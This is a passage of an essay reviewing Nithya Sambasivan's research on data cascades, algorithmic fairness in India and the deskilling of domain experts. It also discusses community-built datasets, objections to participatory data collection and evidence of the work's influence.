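Some of the gaps were deliberate. Women told health workers about missed periods, domestic abuse and husbands who drank, and the workers memorised these details and kept them off the forms. Other gaps arose because workers couldn't safely go everywhere and some people wouldn't let them in. The interviewees had heard of workers from oppressed castes who struggled to get into upper-caste homes. The developers, who knew little of this, treated the gaps as noise and preferred models trained on cleaner data. If they drop incomplete records, they may exclude the people health workers found hardest to reach.

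Thakkar and colleagues did not compare the registers with what happened on the visits, so they can't say how many entries were false. The workers may also have been guarded in the interviews. Sixteen declined to be recorded, and a representative of a local charity joined ten of the interviews. If this affected their answers, they probably understated the fudging.

The workers whom Meena and colleagues interviewed described how people with power over them distorted records. One said that bank officers took out loans in the names of people from her community, gave them 25,000 rupees and kept the rest. Often nobody repaid the loan, and the bank then blocked the worker's account. Supervisors who had lent workers money demanded extra, unrecorded work and threatened to falsify the attendance records of anyone who resisted.

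One employer of sanitation workers tried using face recognition to prevent false attendance records. The system failed to recognise people whose faces were swollen from injuries at work. After protests, the supervisors let workers sign a paper register when the camera failed, and some signed every day to be safe.

### The data cascades study

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners between May and July 2020 to find out how such faults affect AI projects. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 in the United States, 10 in Nigeria, 2 in Kenya and 1 each in Ghana and Uganda. Forty-five were men. All worked in areas where mistakes could hurt someone, most often health (19 people) and food or farming (10).

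The study defines a data cascade as a series of compounding events in which a data problem causes harm further down the line. Ninety-two per cent of the practitioners reported at least one, and 45.3 per cent reported two or more in a project. The researchers sorted the cascades into four kinds:

| Kind of cascade | All | India | East and West Africa | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training data, messy physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
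| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

Cascades from the physical world took the longest to appear, sometimes two to three years. Models trained on spotless images to detect eye disease failed when the pictures had specks of dust on them. Wind or rain could shift a traffic camera enough to stop a model from spotting violations.

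The second kind arises when developers make decisions that need a doctor's, farmer's or ranger's knowledge. In one Indian project, a team trained a model on records of past poaching to predict where poachers would strike next. After deployment, forest patrollers told the team that the predicted places were wrong, and the team learned only then that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. Testing on held-back records would not have exposed this gap. Following the model could have led the patrols, already short of resources, to guard some areas too heavily while poachers moved to others. It could also have made the data worse, since patrollers mostly find poaching where they patrol.

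Rewards conflict when developers need careful data from people who gain nothing by providing it. One community health worker in India said she earned 3,000 rupees a month whether or not she collected good data. Poor documentation can be just as damaging. An American robotics team lost four months of medical data because the records lacked basic descriptions and collaborators had changed the format.

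The 92 per cent figure is the share of interviewees who remembered a cascade, not the share of AI projects that fail. The researchers found many of the interviewees through professional networks and did not examine the datasets or models themselves. Practitioners may also have missed some cascades, since these are slow and hard to trace.

The interviews are also more than six years old, and developers now use many records that no person made. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), another interview study, extends the inquiry to synthetic data, model-assigned labels and the information AI agents use. A model trained on another model's output can learn its errors, which is a new way for a cascade to start.

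### Whether rich countries have the same faults

Critics could object that bad proxies and bad records exist everywhere, so the problem is not particular to the Global South. The data cascades study partly supports this objection, since American practitioners reported physical-world cascades more often than Indian or African practitioners did. Sambasivan's 2019 essay also uses an American example, the COMPAS software for predicting reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS labeled Black offenders as higher risk at almost twice the rate of white offenders.

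But the American practitioners had fewer problems of the other three kinds. Adding up the table gives an average of 1.1 kinds of cascade per person in the United States, 1.5 in India and 1.9 in the African countries. The groups are small and were not randomly selected, so the exact numbers mean little, but Sambasivan and colleagues describe a plausible cause. Practitioners in the United States could mostly start from satellite images, sensors and public datasets, while most of those in India and Africa had to collect data from scratch, through nurses, farmers and patrollers who already had other jobs. The difference is one of degree, and more money and time would reduce it.

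A difference is one of kind when the methods that work in a rich country would fail even if developers applied them fully. Caste is the clearest example, because standard American tests for racial bias have no caste categories and so don't measure how a model treats Dalits. Phone sharing is closer to a difference of degree, since poor families in rich countries share devices too, but a system that assumes one phone number per person will fail much more often where sharing is common.

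Years of attention to a particular bias seem to affect models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models for racial bias using pairs of résumés and found that the direction of the bias had reversed between model generations. One plausible explanation is that developers trained against the familiar bias and overcorrected. ImplicitBBQ, by contrast, found a strong caste bias in the usual direction. The two studies used different tests and models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

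## Proposals for data practice that fits its context

Most of Sambasivan's proposals come from the closing part of *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*. She and her co-authors present that part as a research agenda for algorithmic fairness, the study of how to define, measure and reduce unequal treatment of groups by models. The agenda contains more questions than instructions, and some of its proposals are much easier to act on than others.

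### What Sambasivan asks for

In her 2019 essay on technology for social good, Sambasivan says teams should first ask whether they need technology at all. The India study raises a similar doubt about data, because being "data-driven" may conflict with local values and goals.

A team that goes ahead should distrust Indian datasets until it has good reason to trust them. The study doesn't say how to judge when that point is reached, but it recommends combining analysis of the records with observation of the people and places they come from. For example, a researcher who sits in on a household survey could discover that a husband is answering for his wife.

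The team should also question its categories. Members of the Hijra community, a marginalised intersex or transgender group, may share a home. One researcher pointed out that a model built around family units may miss such a household or treat it as fraudulent.

The most abstract proposal is to treat data "as dialogue". In India, much data passes through front-line workers whom people know and respect, so a record depends on both the person who writes it and the person it describes. The study therefore recommends that developers build ties with these workers and learn from them. A woman may answer questions because she trusts the health worker, but that trust may not extend to a company that later trains a model on her answers. To address this, the study suggests that workers explain possible later uses when they ask for consent, or that communities manage their data jointly through trusts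 and co-operatives. Explaining later uses is difficult because developers often reuse records for purposes that nobody had in mind when the records were made. Joint management handles this better, since the community can decide again when a new use comes up.

Affected communities should also help choose the problem, say what counts as fair and design the system. Nearly all the interviewees discussed reservations, India's constitutional quotas for disadvantaged groups, as a way to make algorithms fair. Common fairness measures draw on American law and have no equivalent to these quotas.

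Finally, the study recommends that researchers work with journalists, courts and advocacy groups that can hold developers to account. Interviewees said that Indian technology journalists mostly covered launches and investments.

### Why a focus on models produces brittle systems

In the abstract of her talk "All Equation, No Human", which shares its title with a 2022 essay, Sambasivan (2022) argues that developers glamourise model building and judge success by a model's performance. She says they also undervalue data work, reduce experts to data-entry operators and rely on ideas of fairness that don't carry over outside the West. She concludes that this produces "brittle and reductive interventions", which displace complex systems that were working in poor communities.

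Her studies suggest that the brittleness arises because developers earn credit for raising a test score, and so have little reason to look for problems the test can't detect. In the poaching project from the data cascades study, forest patrollers could have warned the team about attacks missing from the data, but the team heard from them only after deployment.

Interviewees in the India study said that AI systems had displaced the local officials and front-line workers who used to help marginalised people sort out problems. One researcher said that when a central server makes the decisions, people don't know why their welfare has stopped or whom to ask.

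The argument about brittleness is better supported than the one about displacement. Showing that a model replaced something better would require comparing results before and after, which the interviews don't do. Older systems also had serious faults, including bribery. A better model can solve some data problems, such as dust on eye photographs, by itself, though no model can learn from unrecorded attacks.

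### How developers see experts

Domain experts are people who know the field in which a model will be used, such as farmers or radiologists. *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (2022), by Sambasivan and Rajesh Veeraraghavan, draws on 68 interviews with AI developers building for low-resource settings. The developers typecast these experts as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardised tasks. When the data were poor, developers blamed the experts' work habits and saw the experts as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant. They then tried to improve the data by disciplining the experts.

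Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this deskilling, because the project uses an expert's labour while ignoring most of what the expert knows. They want developers to treat domain experts as full technical experts who help create both datasets and models, and to account for the surplus labour that goes into the models.

The developers were sometimes right about the data, since the data stewards whom Thakkar and colleagues interviewed also reported fudged entries. But per-task pay and surprise checks had probably encouraged the fudging, so more discipline could have made it worse. Developers might have learned this by asking the health workers.

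The interviews are good evidence of how developers think about experts but weaker evidence of how experts experience the work, and they can't show that co-creation produces better models.

### What would change in one project

Suppose a health office serves 1,000 households and its one health worker can visit 100 a month. The office wants a model to rank households by need. *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021), from the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, mentions a similar real project, in which researchers hoped to predict which expectant mothers would drop out of health programmes.

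Before deciding whether to build the model, the office should compare it with simpler options, such as visiting every pregnant woman first or letting the health worker choose. If the problem is that one worker can't cover 1,000 households, a second worker may help more than a ranking.

**Choosing the target.** Past clinic visits are the easiest target because the office already has the figures, but they are a poor proxy for need. Residents and the health worker might propose a different target, such as whether someone has gone without treatment they needed. The office would have to collect new data for that.

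To check the records, the team would walk through the area with the health worker and look for homes missing from the register. It would ask what counts as a household, so that migrant workers or a Hijra home aren't left out. It would also ask which facts women want kept off the form. Recording a history of domestic abuse might improve the ranking, but it could put a woman in danger if her husband saw the form.

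**Defining fairness.** Suppose 800 households live in the main village, where 80 need a visit, and 200 live in a Dalit hamlet, where 60 do. Even if every visit goes to a household in need, 100 visits can't cover all 140. The office could divide them in several ways:

| Rule | Main village: visits (share of need met) | Dalit hamlet: visits (share of need met) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to population | 80 (100%) | 20 (33%) |
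| Equal chance for each household in need | 57 (71%) | 43 (72%) |
| Half of visits reserved for the hamlet | 50 (63%) | 50 (83%) |

The second rule resembles "equal opportunity", one of the measures that the India study traces to American law. Here it serves the hamlet much better than a quota based on population would, so a rule's local origin doesn't make it fairer. A larger quota might be justified as repair for past neglect. That is a question of values, and residents should have a say in it. But they may disagree, and upper-caste families could dominate an open meeting, so advice to let the community decide is incomplete until someone settles who speaks for the hamlet.

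**Testing.** The office could reserve 10 of the 100 visits for homes chosen at random, including some that are not on the register. Otherwise it would learn only about households the model already ranks highly. This would leave up to ten fewer visits for households the model predicts are in need.

**Correcting errors after launch.** The health worker should be able to add a household to the list, and residents should know whom to contact. NITI Aayog describes a good precedent in India's public health insurance scheme, which uses AI to flag possible fraud. A flag never stops a patient's treatment. It delays payment to the hospital while officials investigate, so the hospital bears the burden of a false alarm, not the patient. In the Aadhaar case that the Carnegie Endowment describes, by contrast, Yogita herself had to get the system to accept her.

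Much of this is ordinary good practice, and a careful statistician would recommend the random visits without having read Sambasivan. Her more distinctive demands, which are also the hardest to carry out, are that residents help choose the target and the fairness rule and that the health worker has a say in the design.

### Two datasets built with the people they describe

World Wide Dishes and ORBIT India illustrate some of these proposals in practice. Both are datasets, so they test the proposals about collection but provide little evidence about fairness rules or redress.

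World Wide Dishes contains text and images about food and the customs around it. Its builders wanted to fill gaps in datasets taken from the internet, where many cuisines hardly appear. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how they opened the project to any community member and let contributors influence what it collected. The paper contrasts this with the usual approach, in which a company hires data workers and tells them what counts as an acceptable answer. Such companies may flag a shared account as fraud, even though a household may have only one computer.

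The project depended on mediators called community ambassadors. They built trust with contributors, enabled them to take part, and explained what information about a dish would be meaningful to the people who cook it. This work is easy to overlook because little of it is visible in the finished dataset. Hall and colleagues also report tensions during the project, which they attribute to deeper problems in how the field develops AI. They are looking back on a dataset they built, so they know the labour well but are not neutral judges of the result.

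Blind people can train a "teachable" object recogniser to find their own belongings, such as a set of keys, by filming them. An earlier dataset, ORBIT, came mostly from blind and low-vision people in the UK and Canada. *The ORBIT India Dataset*, by Gesu India, Martin Grayson and colleagues (2026), extended it to India with 587 videos of 76 objects.

The dataset's 105,243 images come from those videos, an average of 179 per video, so many of the images must be nearly identical. According to A11y Paradise's *ORBIT Dataset*, an accessibility reference page, 12 people collected the Indian data, while 67 people recorded 3,822 videos of 486 objects for the original. Each person recorded an average of 49 videos in India and 57 in the original, so the Indian dataset is small mainly because few people took part. Twelve people can't represent the homes and belongings of blind people across India.

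Still, blind users' videos often have the poor framing, blur and low light that a recogniser has to cope with, and that sighted photographers would probably avoid. India and colleagues treat the project's difficulties as findings, and use them to recommend how to adapt collection methods from richer settings to poorer ones. The project included blind Indians in the data, but it started from a task and a protocol that researchers had developed elsewhere. Sambasivan's proposals would involve the collectors earlier, in deciding what the technology should do.

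### Objections

Participation takes time, as IDinsight's *The reality behind a machine learning dataset* shows in its description of fieldwork for a dataset of farm plots in one Indian district. Sixteen survey workers were each to visit about 45 households. Each visit lasted from 30 minutes to more than two hours and started with what sounded like a friendly chat. That amounts to about 720 visits and roughly 360 to 1,440 hours of conversation, excluding travel. A web scraper could collect far more data in that time, but it could not collect the data about those farms.

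Community participation doesn't have to produce all of a model's training data. A few hundred careful records can reveal where a large model fails, even if they are far too few to train one. This answers doubts about scale better than pointing to large community projects, as Hall and colleagues do with Aya, a language dataset with collaborators in 119 countries and 513 million entries in 114 languages. Most of those entries came from translating or reformatting existing datasets, so the total greatly overstates how much people wrote.

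Participation can also burden the people it is meant to help. Hall and colleagues cite research on the "epistemic burden" of having to produce data about one's own life, and on projects that make marginalised people feel singled out. They also say that most participatory AI projects fall short of their promises and that system designers often gain the most. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine-learning researchers define expertise, warns that work with domain experts can be extractive too. This is a serious problem for the deskilling paper's remedy, because health workers who are already overworked and badly paid have little time to co-create a model. They would need pay and fewer other duties, and the project's budget would have to cover both.

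A team may consult people and then build what it had already planned. One way to check for this is to ask which decision the participants changed. If residents objected to the health office's target and the office kept it without giving a reason, the residents had no real say.

The most worrying evidence comes from *Responsible AI as Hegemony* (Ghoshal, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 AI practitioners in companies and universities in India. The researchers found that organisations displayed commitments to responsible AI while protecting their own priorities from ethical challenge. Practitioners from marginalised castes who wanted AI to correct past injustice went unheard. Criticism that survived became technical fixes that did not change who held power in the organisation. Practitioners regularly recognised harm but lacked the authority, protection or collective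 support to act.

The study is small, but the problem extends beyond India. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners and found that limited training and uneven organisational support remain substantial barriers.

These findings weaken proposals that rely on developers learning to see data differently. If practitioners already recognise the harm, more awareness won't help much unless someone can stop or change a project. Ghoshal and colleagues propose anonymous reporting channels, ethics residencies funded through companies' social-responsibility programmes, and lists of harms based on what communities know. Anonymous reporting would protect the person who complains but wouldn't oblige anyone to respond. The India study's call for outside scrutiny looks more promising because a court or regulator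 can impose consequences, though it is also the part of the agenda that a development team can do least to bring about.

### Documented influence

Researchers still cite this work. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026), on gaps in language models' safety across languages, cites the India fairness study, and *What Makes An Expert?* cites the deskilling paper. These citations don't show whether developers have changed their practice.

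The biography that accompanied Sambasivan's 2022 talk credits her research with motivating a track for datasets at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and with influencing the Indian government's strategy for responsible AI. It also credits her work with reshaping Google's strategy for emerging markets and leading to products that affected millions of users.

Independent evidence partly supports the NeurIPS claim. Vanschoren and Yeung open *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* with the sentence "There are no good models without good data" and cite Sambasivan and colleagues' 2021 paper for it. They also give other reasons for the track, including that NeurIPS had been accepting fewer than five papers a year that proposed new datasets. Her work helped to make the case, though the organisers may well have created the track without it. In a later post, Vanschoren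 and Yeung reported that the track received 484 papers in its first year and accepted 174. Publishing more datasets addresses her complaint that data work earns little credit, but the new datasets can still leave out the people whom earlier ones missed.

There is less evidence for the policy claim. NITI Aayog published the first part of India's strategy in February 2021, and its acknowledgements list Google but not Sambasivan. In the document, NITI Aayog names caste as a possible ground for biased decisions and warns that errors could exclude people from public services. Both points match her concerns, but NITI Aayog had consulted widely for 15 months and could have heard them from many people.
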